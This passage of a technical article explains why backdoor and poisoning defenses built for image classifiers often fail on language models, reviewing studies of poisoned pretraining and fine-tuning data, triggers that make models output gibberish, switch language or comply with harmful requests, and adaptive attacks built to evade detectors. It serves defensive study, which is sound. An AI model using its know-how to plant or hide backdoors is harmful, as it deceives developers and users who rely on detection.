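# Why Defenses Built for Image Classifiers Often Fail on Generative Language Models

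## How image classifiers and language models differ as things to defend

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defenses against those attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, divides these systems into two classes. Predictive systems, such as image classifiers, sort an input into a category or estimate a number. Generative systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce new content. Between about 2017 and 2021, researchers built many defenses and tested them mostly on image classifiers. Later, they tried many of the same methods on language models. A ported defense is a method designed for image classifiers and later applied to a language model, with or without changes and often by different people.

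Image classifiers and language models are both neural networks that learn by gradually adjusting their weights, and they do the same arithmetic at the last step. But they differ in their inputs, outputs and training data, and a defense can depend on any of these.

### The image classifier

An image reaches the network as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel in each color channel. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, give the standard description of what happens next. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ:

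aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The vector aᵢ is the network's hidden representation of the image at layer i. The output step computes one score per class from the last of these vectors, a_L. A function called softmax then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model's answer is the class with the largest probability. The number of classes, M, can be very small. It is ten for a network that reads handwritten digits, and it was three for the traffic sign detector that Gu and colleagues attacked (stop signs, speed-limit signs, warning signs).

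Training requires images labeled with their correct class. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels across the dataset. Each image has exactly one label, and the developer evaluates the finished model by counting its correct answers on images held back from training. The defender of an image classifier therefore starts with a short list of possible outputs, a dataset sorted into M classes, and a single vector per image, a_L, on which the decision entirely depends.

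### The generative language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the training loss as

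L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, …, x₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually followed.

Each step is therefore a classification, with tokens as the classes. But a modern vocabulary can hold about 200,000 tokens, and a reply takes many steps, so there are about 10¹⁰⁶ possible strings of just 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still too many to list. A language model also computes a hidden vector at every layer for every token position, so a text of 500 tokens has 500 last-layer vectors, whereas an image has one.

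Vassilev and colleagues describe the stages of language model training using InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. *Pretraining* uses enormous amounts of internet text of mixed quality, which needs no labeling because the correct output at each position is the next token. *Instruction tuning*, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning, continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. In *preference training*, people compare alternative responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward responses that score well with the reward model. Instruction tuning and preference training are both forms of alignment training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions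 and act as its developers intend.

A language model's pretraining data are a mass of text that isn't sorted into classes. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that similar or identical passages can appear many times in this text and that the boundary between one data point and the next is unclear. Instruction data have more structure because each prompt is paired with a response, but the responses are free text, and two good responses to the same prompt may have almost no words in common.

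### Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker alters after the model is trained so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In the most famous case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that a network classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a pattern too faint for a person to see. The network then classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed each input value by only 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

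Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n inputs by a weight and summing the results. An attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount δ, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by δmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Each shift is too small to see, but a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the total can be large. A deep network is not a plain weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it behaves enough like one for the attack to work. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to determine which way to shift each pixel.

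Words can't be changed by tiny fractions the way pixel values can. Even so, *adversarial example* in language research first meant something close to the image version. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes small edits that keep the meaning of the input but drastically change the prediction. For example, swapping in a synonym might change a sentiment model's classification of a film review from positive to negative. For generative models, the usual example is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are strings of gibberish, found by automatic search, that the attacker appends to a request. These don't have to be small or preserve any meaning, because the output is forbidden whatever the input was.

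*Poisoning* attacks the model earlier, by altering part of the training data to change what the model learns. The poison rate, ε, is the share of training examples that are poisoned. The crudest version for images is label flipping, in which the attacker adds, say, pictures of cats labeled "dog", and the network learns the wrong answer. For text, Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters. Researchers planted spam messages containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. An ordinary accuracy test usually reveals damage of this general kind.

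A *backdoor* is built to get past that test. It is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. The output or behavior it produces is the *target*. Gu and colleagues added copies of traffic sign pictures to a training set with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and labeled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a clean network. Then they stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

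Backdoors in text work the same way, with a word or phrase as the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a few poisoned documents scattered through the pretraining data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. In a second experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. In a third, with the poisoning done at the fine-tuning stage, it was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused.

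In that study, poisoning succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Poisoned data is the most common way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who supplies a finished model can also tamper with the training procedure or the weights. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning to distinguish it from data poisoning, and complain that the literature often uses one word for both. They also separate fixed triggers and targets from conceptual ones. The rare string "cf", often used in early experiments,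 is a fixed trigger, while a style of sentence construction is a conceptual one. An example of a conceptual target is a reply that contains an insult, whereas in a classifier the target is normally a single class.

### Measuring attacks and defenses

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. *Clean accuracy* is performance on ordinary inputs. With Gu and colleagues' yellow square, the attack success rate was 90.3% and clean accuracy was 89.3%. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the attack success rate without losing much clean accuracy.

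A network's average accuracy can stay close to normal while its accuracy on one class falls sharply. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, the traffic sign network's accuracy on clean images was 87.1%, about three points below normal, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Two more numbers measure how well a defense detects poisoned examples or suspicious inputs. The *true positive rate* is the share of bad items that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good items that it flags. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses two other terms common in this literature. Its false rejection rate is the false positive rate, and its false acceptance rate is the share of bad items that the detector misses.

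Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 of the 10,000 examples in a training set, so ε is 1%. A detector flags 90 of the poisoned examples and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, which gives it a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Even with these rates, only 90 of the 585 flagged examples, about 15%, are poisoned, and ten poisoned ones remain in the data. The developer removes all 585, trains a model on the rest and tests it. Of 200 test inputs with the trigger, 60 produce the target, so the attack success rate is 30%. The model gets 930 of 1,000 ordinary inputs right, so its clean accuracy is 93%. If the same model without the defense would have had an attack success rate of 98% and a clean accuracy of 95%, the defense has lowered the first by 68 points and the second by two.

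The false positive rate matters more as poison gets rarer. If the same detector screened the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, roughly one flagged document in 35,000 would be poisoned, assuming for simplicity that all documents are the same length.

With generated text, researchers first have to decide what counts as a successful attack. This was easy in the language-switching experiment, where the attack success rate was the percentage of triggered outputs that changed language. For the gibberish experiment, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. They had another language model read the replies to tell compliance from refusal. Rando and colleagues warn that automatic judges of this kind often score any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, so two papers' attack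 success rates may not measure the same thing.

Clean accuracy has a similar problem, because the measure used for a language model depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues list the measures used in its place, including exact match for question answering and word overlap with a reference text for translation and summaries. Fendley and colleagues therefore prefer the term "clean performance." "Clean accuracy" is still more common, and for a language model it covers whichever of these measures the experimenters chose.

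### Assumptions behind the image defenses

Defenses built for image classifiers rely on assumptions about the image setting, some stated and some not. Seven of these assumptions help explain why the defenses often fail on language models.

1. The model has few possible outputs. A defender can then examine them one at a time. Even the list of ordered pairs, "this digit misread as that one", has only 90 entries for a digit reader, and Gu and colleagues tried every one.

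2. The training data come grouped by label. If a backdoor sends stop signs to "speed limit", the poisoned pictures all sit in the speed-limit pile, and a defender can look through that pile for members that don't belong.

3. Poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in the model's hidden representations, above all near the last layer. This is *latent separability*. Gu and colleagues found early support for it in the traffic sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that pick out visual features) were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

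4. A label settles what is correct. A panda under a faint pattern is still a panda, so the defender knows the right answer for an attacked image and can both score the model against it and train on it.

5. The attacker makes a small, continuous change to the input. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) observes that most work on adversarial training for images studies changes within a fixed mathematical distance of the original. Rando and colleagues give 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel as a typical limit.

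6. Poison is a minority of the data. The clean examples then establish what normal looks like, and in any kind of vote they win. The digit attack of Gu and colleagues succeeded with backdoored images as 10% of the training set.

7. Training is a single run that the defender can afford, and can afford to repeat. Retraining after a clean-up costs one more run, and training separate models on separate parts of the data costs several. In 2017 Gu and colleagues could write that adapting an existing image network often took a few hours on one graphics processor. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens of text for training a language model of 520 billion parameters.

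## Finding poisoned training examples by their hidden representations

If latent separability holds, a developer can train a model on the suspect data, remove the examples whose hidden representations stand apart from the rest, and train again. Two methods from 2018, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, work this way, and researchers still test new attacks against both. Both methods first sort the training examples by label, but free text has no labels to sort by.

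### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from an idea about how a backdoor forms. The trigger by itself is enough to predict the label the attacker chose, so training strengthens the network's response to it. One odd pixel barely changes the list of numbers that makes up an image, but by the last few layers it can shift the hidden representation a long way. Their method looks for that shift:

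1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Take all the training examples with one label, say "bird", and record the hidden representation R(xᵢ) of each one at a layer near the output.
3. Compute the average of these vectors, R̂, and subtract it from each of them. The centered vectors are the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find v, the top right singular vector of M. This is the direction along which the centered vectors are most spread out.
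5. Give each example an outlier score, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If at most a share ε of the examples with this label is poisoned, remove a share of 1.5ε.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Removing 1.5ε instead of ε leaves a margin for error, but it also removes clean data. If 250 images under one label are poisoned, the developer removes 375, at least 125 of them clean. Because the developer doesn't know which label the attacker chose, they remove the same share from every other label too. They also have to guess ε, which here means the poison rate within one label, not in the whole dataset.

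Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They marked images from one class with a single pixel, an X or an L, labeled them as another class (the target), and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. Networks trained on this data classified 74% to 99.9% of marked test images as the target class. After one round of removal and retraining, this rate fell to between 0% and 8.3%, and it was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained only on clean data. Accuracy on unmarked test images stayed at 92% to 93%.

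In 33 of 36 runs, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after the removal. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

The hidden representations were essential, since the same calculation on raw pixels failed to find the poison. Simpler measures also did badly. Poisoned and clean images overlapped a good deal in the lengths of their hidden vectors and in their positions along a random direction. Tran and colleagues then merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to see whether a more varied class would hide the poison. It didn't, and at most six poisoned images remained in any of those runs.

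### How far apart the groups have to be

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Take the examples with one label, and suppose that neither the clean group nor the poisoned group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Write μ_D for the average clean vector and μ_W for the average poisoned one. The method can separate the two groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here, v "separates" the clean examples from the poisoned ones if, for some cutoff along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it.

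The distance between the two averages has to be at least σ√(6/ε). This minimum is about 11σ at a poison rate ε of 5% and about 77σ at 0.1%.

Rarer poison has to lie farther from the clean examples because the method looks for the direction with the most variance. Let Δ be the distance between the clean and poisoned averages. Along the line that joins them, having two groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance. At a poison rate of 5% and a distance of 11σ, that is about 5.7σ², while the ordinary variation in any direction is at most σ², so v points roughly along the line. With the same distance and a poison rate of 0.1%, the addition is only 0.12σ². An ordinary difference among the clean images, such as in their backgrounds, can then have a larger variance, and v points along that instead.

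The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work when the groups are closer together. Tran and colleagues call the choice of constants "somewhat arbitrary", and the proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution and is loose for most. In two of their experiments, adding the poison moved the average vector by 6.2 and 7.3 units. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as seems likely from the rest of the paper, the clean and poisoned averages were about 68 and 81 units apart. The largest standard deviation of the clean images was roughly 17 units in the first experiment and 14 in the second, so the groups were about four and six standard deviations apart. The condition requires eight at that poison rate, yet in every run on this network with 500 poisoned images, the method removed all but seven or fewer. The formula is more useful as a guide to how quickly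 the task gets harder as ε falls.

It also shows how much the labels help. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are 5% of the images with one label but only 0.5% of the training set. Without labels, the developer would have to treat all 50,000 images as one group, and the required distance would rise from 11σ to about 35σ. Poisoning succeeded at a rate of 0.00016% in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, and at that rate the required distance would be about 1,900σ.

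### Activation Clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) divide the examples in each class into two groups instead of scoring them one at a time. They argue that a backdoored network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons, and that the difference should be visible in its last hidden layer. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, collects that layer's vectors for one class, reduces their dimensions, and splits them into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

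This algorithm returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the developer needs to check whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a clean class split into roughly equal halves, while poison formed a small cluster of its own. Another check is the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious if its score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The check that takes the most computation is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify that cluster. If the retrained network gives most of the examples their original label, the cluster was probably clean.

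Unlike earlier defenses, Activation Clustering needs no trusted data, but it assumes that most of each class is clean. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means separated poisoned examples from clean ones more than 99% of the time. The method therefore worked on text from the beginning. But the film review model only classified reviews as positive or negative, and the poisoned reviews all ended with the same odd word.

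### Poison that doesn't form a group

Both methods look for a side effect of the backdoor, but an attacker can plant a backdoor that produces little of that effect. Researchers showed this on images before most of the work on language models was done.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, made poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class, with the correct label and no visible trigger. Only their hidden representations are unusual, resembling those of images from another class with the trigger added. In the main experiment, accuracy on test images with the trigger fell from 99% to 44%. Saha and colleagues then ran Spectral Signatures on the target class, which had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and told the method which class to examine. It removed 135 images for each of the ten pairs of classes tested. For eight pairs,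 all 135 were clean, and for the other two, the method caught 8 and 55 of the poisoned images.

The training setup probably contributed to this result. Saha and colleagues retrained only the final layer of an existing network, so the layers that produced the hidden representations never trained on the poison and could not have learned to amplify the trigger. However, developers often adapt networks this way.

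In the more usual setting, the victim trains the whole network from scratch. For an adaptive evaluation in that setting, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks to evade the defenses in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Some of their training images had the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the network couldn't fit the data by responding to the trigger alone. They also made the triggers in the training data faint and varied so that the poisoned images would not cluster together in the network's hidden representations. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each defense removed from CIFAR-10 when the training set contained 150 mislabeled images. SPECTRE is a later, stronger defense related to Spectral Signatures.

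| Defense | Simple patch | Blended pattern | Adaptive blended pattern | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 98% | 54% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96% | 7% | 0% |

The adaptive patch attack still succeeded 93% of the time after filtering with Spectral Signatures and retraining. Activation Clustering also missed all the poisoned examples in the blended attack, which is from 2017 and wasn't designed to evade defenses.

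When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabeled images to 1,000, the defenses found much more of the poison despite the adaptive attacks. The attacks also did not fully remove the difference between poisoned and clean images, though they made it too small for these methods to find. The two groups still differed somewhat when the researchers fitted a boundary using the knowledge of which images were poisoned.

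Groups can also overlap without any deliberate attempt to hide a backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean vectors separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues did remove most single-pixel poison, so detection can still work when separation is weak, but there is less room for error. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines backdoors that arise in ordinary training, without an attacker. Activation Clustering gave overlapping silhouette scores to sets of images with and without such triggers, and many of the clean sets had the higher scores.

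Some of the later failures on language models, then, are weaknesses of the methods themselves. The move to sequence output added others.

### Models that read and write code

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) was an early attempt to adapt Spectral Signatures to models that output sequences. The models read the body of a function in a computer program and generated a name for it. The trigger was a piece of dead code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect. Some attacks used the same piece every time, and others used a set of rules to generate a new piece for each example. The target output was either the fixed name "create entry" or the correct name with "new" in front.

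The researchers had no labels to group the examples by, because a function can have almost any name. When the target is "new" plus the correct name, the poisoned examples don't share a single output. So the researchers treated the whole training set of more than 400,000 functions as one group.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also had to decide which vector should represent a function. In an image classifier, the obvious candidate is the vector just before the output. The models they studied have an encoder, which turns the program into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the name one token at a time. For each token, the decoder computes a context vector, a weighted mix of the encoder's vectors. They tried both the encoder's output and the context vectors on the seq2seq architecture, which reads the program as a string of tokens, and on code2seq, which reads paths through the program's grammatical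 structure. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that the method removed from the Java data when both the dead code and the target name were fixed.

| Model and poison rate | Encoder output | Context vectors |
|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, 1% | 99.6% | 0% |
| seq2seq, 5% | 100% | 100% |
| code2seq, 1% | 0% | 64.5% |
| code2seq, 5% | 17.6% | 96.9% |

At a poison rate of 1%, the vector that exposed nearly all the poison in one model exposed none in the other. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attribute the poor result for code2seq to its encoder output being a plain average over all the paths, which isn't very informative. They could compare the two choices of vector because they had planted the poison themselves, but a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't make that comparison.

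Finally, a single direction often wasn't enough. Dead code can change a program in more varied ways than a mark changes an image, so its effects may spread over several directions in the hidden representation. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore scored each example by its distance from the average along the top ten singular vectors together. Adding more vectors didn't always help, and they chose ten as a compromise between performance and the amount of computation.

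With these changes and the better representation for each model, the method removed over 90% of the poison in all but one of the attacks with a poison rate of 5% or more. In one code2seq experiment at a 5% poison rate, however, the attack still succeeded 32% of the time after the method removed 96% of the poisoned examples. About 1,000 poisoned functions remained, which is a lot if the attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

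### Later tests on code

Later researchers adopted the version with ten singular vectors and usually reported that it did poorly. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked whether its settings caused the poor results. They trained CodeBERT and CodeT5, two language models for code, to describe Python functions in one sentence, and poisoned the training data so that a trigger would produce a fixed false description. They tested three kinds of trigger, each at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defense, all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

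With the usual settings, Spectral Signatures stopped four of the attacks completely. Another four still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and one succeeded 39% of the time. Le and colleagues then tried 28 combinations of settings to find the best defense against each attack. This helped a lot in some cases. When the trigger was a varying piece of dead code and the poison rate was 5%, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 4%. But at a poison rate of 10%, the same kind of trigger still worked 99% of the time under the best settings they found.

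But finding the best settings meant retraining a model for each combination and testing it with the real trigger, which a developer doesn't have. The best settings also depended on the poison rate, another thing a developer doesn't know. At a 1% poison rate, the attack still succeeded 11% of the time on average with ten or more singular vectors, compared with 98% with three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better on average, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

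Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed, which most studies report, only weakly predicts whether the attack still works. Its rank correlation with the success of the defense was 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean.

The poisoned functions that the method missed were longer than the ones it caught when it used CodeBERT's vectors, but mostly shorter when it used CodeT5's. Ordinary properties of code such as length and complexity seem to affect the representations enough to interfere with detection.

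Their last experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters that, like the models behind chatbots, has only a decoder. The poison rate was 1%. With the usual ten vectors, attacks with the three kinds of trigger succeeded 25%, 100% and 100% of the time. With 50 vectors, the figures were 12.5%, 50% and 100%. The last of these attacks still succeeded every time even though less than 0.1% of the remaining training data was poisoned. However, all the success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that Le and colleagues calculated them from very few examples.

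All these attacks used a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested poison without one. The training data paired descriptions of programming tasks with Python code, and the poisoned pairs replaced secure code with insecure code that does the same job. The descriptions didn't change, so the input contained nothing unusual for the network to amplify.

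Improta measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is low if either measure is low. The best scores were 34 for Spectral Signatures and 40 for Activation Clustering, both at a poison rate of 20%, which is far more than an attacker is likely to need. On clean data, one version of Activation Clustering flagged 61% of the examples as poisoned.

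The dataset had only about 1,200 training pairs, which may explain part of this. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for finite datasets needs more examples as the vectors get longer, and 1,200 is few for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. But Semgrep, a simpler tool that scans code for known security flaws, did better on the same data, with an F1 score of 40 at a poison rate of 5% and 70 at 20%. It looks for the harmful code directly, so it doesn't depend on the poisoned examples resembling one another, though it still missed about 40% of them.

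### Free-form question answering

In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested detection on larger models that write ordinary text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on four question-and-answer datasets and poisoned 10% of each. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, or a pair of words in different parts of the prompt. The target output was a normal answer followed by a sentence directing the reader to a malicious link. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 82% to 99% of the time.

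One of the defenses they tried was CUBE, a 2022 method that, like Activation Clustering, clusters hidden states from the last layer. It found every poisoned example in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, and the attack success rate fell to zero. But its F1 scores ranged from 25 to 70, because it also discarded many clean examples. If a method catches every poisoned example and the poison rate is 10%, an F1 score of 25 means that only about one in seven flagged examples was poisoned and that the method discarded about two-thirds of the clean data. At an F1 score of 70, it discarded about a tenth. On WebQA, one of the datasets, losing clean data cut the share of questions the model answered correctly from about 47% to 38% or 39%.

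Plots of the hidden states suggest why. On one dataset, the clean examples formed two separate clusters, and so did the poisoned ones. A clustering algorithm can find such groups, but it can't distinguish differences caused by poison from those caused by the variety of the questions. In an image dataset, sorting the examples by label first would have removed much of that variety within each group.

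Wu and colleagues proposed clustering gradients instead. The gradient for a training example gives the direction in which training on that example would push the model's weights. Their method, GraCeFul, computes this gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the last hidden vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the gradient into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, keeps only the lowest ones, and compresses the result to 32 numbers per example. A clustering algorithm divides the examples into two groups, and the developer discards the smaller one.

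GraCeFul had F1 scores between 93 and 100, and the attack success rate was zero in all twelve tests. Clean accuracy stayed within about three points of the undefended model. GraCeFul was faster than CUBE, which has to train the model on the poisoned data before clustering. On one dataset, filtering took 40 minutes with GraCeFul and 114 with CUBE, while ordinary training took 252. However, storing the output layer's very large gradients takes a lot of memory.

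The choice of layer mattered here too. Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer. But the filter failed with gradients from the first attention layer, and the three attacks succeeded 60%, 92% and 99% of the time.

The attacks in these tests were easy for this kind of method to detect. All the triggers were words or sentences inserted into the prompt, and every poisoned answer ended with the same sentence. Gradients near the output depend heavily on which words the model is learning to write, so the gradients of the poisoned examples would probably have looked alike whatever the trigger was. A developer could also have found this poison by searching the answers for a sentence that appears in a tenth of them. Wu and colleagues did not test an attack that teaches the model a tendency, such as a favorable view of some company. In that case each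 poisoned answer could be worded differently, leaving no repeated sentence to find.

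## Scanning a finished model by reconstructing the trigger

Filtering out poisoned examples requires the training data. People who download a finished model usually don't have that data, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. For image classifiers, the best-known method is *trigger inversion*, searching for an input pattern that makes the model produce one fixed output. If a very small pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

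### Neural Cleanse

The standard method, introduced by Wang, Yao and colleagues in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign every image to a given class. It repeats the search for each class because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. A small yellow square may be enough to make a backdoored traffic sign network classify every sign as a speed-limit sign, whereas a clean network would require large changes. The smallest pattern for the attacker's class therefore can't be larger than the trigger, while the smallest patterns for the other classes should be much larger.

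A candidate pattern has two parts. One is a set of colors, Δ. The other is a mask, m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it completely). Applying the pattern to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class y, the method looks for the m and Δ that minimize

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's prediction, and the loss ℓ is low when the network puts the altered images in class y. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels that the pattern covers, and λ sets the penalty for size. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern still worked on more than 99% of the clean images. Because m and Δ vary continuously, the search can follow the gradient and adjust every pixel a little at a time.

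The defender now has one pattern size per class and needs to check whether any is abnormally small. The method calculates each class's distance from the median size, then multiplies the median of these distances by 1.4826 to get the typical spread. (The constant makes the spread equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution.) A class's anomaly index is its distance divided by this spread. The method flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

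Suppose the patterns for the ten classes of a digit reader have sizes 12, 52, 56, 58, 60, 64, 66, 70, 74 and 80. The median is 62 and the median distance from it is 7, so the typical spread is about 10.4. The smallest pattern has an anomaly index of 50/10.4, or about 4.8, so the method flags its class. The next smallest has an index of about 1.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces and had between 10 and 2,622 classes. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The method flagged the backdoor's target class every time, but it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets in one face recognition network and one in another.

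The reconstructed patterns didn't have to match the real triggers to set off the backdoors. In four of the networks, the trigger was a white square, and the search found a similar patch in the same place. In the other two, the patterns were in different places and about 6 and 11 times smaller than the real triggers, but they still worked.

On a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, each search took 14.6 seconds, and the full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut the scan to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones. For their largest networks, a full scan could take 17 days.

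The outlier test works only when the trigger is small and most classes are clean. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it stopped working when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. The searches still reconstructed those triggers, but with so many small patterns, none stood out. An attacker can also build a trigger that works only on images from one class. To find it, the defender has to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 1,806 searches for the traffic signs instead of 43.

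### Text classifiers

A sentiment classifier has two classes, so a scanner needs only two searches. Words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels, so the text scanners PICCOLO and DBS search over embeddings, the vectors that represent words or tokens inside the model. They then convert the result back into text.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested both scanners, along with a detector that classifies a model using statistics of its weights. They began with 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a series of backdoor detection competitions hosted by NIST. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean ones. DBS caught 69%, with false alarms on 17%. The weight-based detector also caught 69% but raised no false alarms.

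Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored classifiers on film reviews and on posts labeled for hate speech. They varied how intensively each model learned from the poisoned examples. Compared with ordinary training, both lighter and heavier training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Even with ordinary training, PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoored film review models.

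An analysis of models with a sentence as the trigger suggests why. With light training, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training. A scanner that found the trigger would probably have dismissed it, because a real trigger is supposed to have a low loss. Heavy training made the loss low at the exact trigger but left almost no gradient in a large area around it to guide the search. The detection rates on the competition models therefore depended partly on how the organizers had trained them, even with only two possible outputs.

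### Too many possible targets

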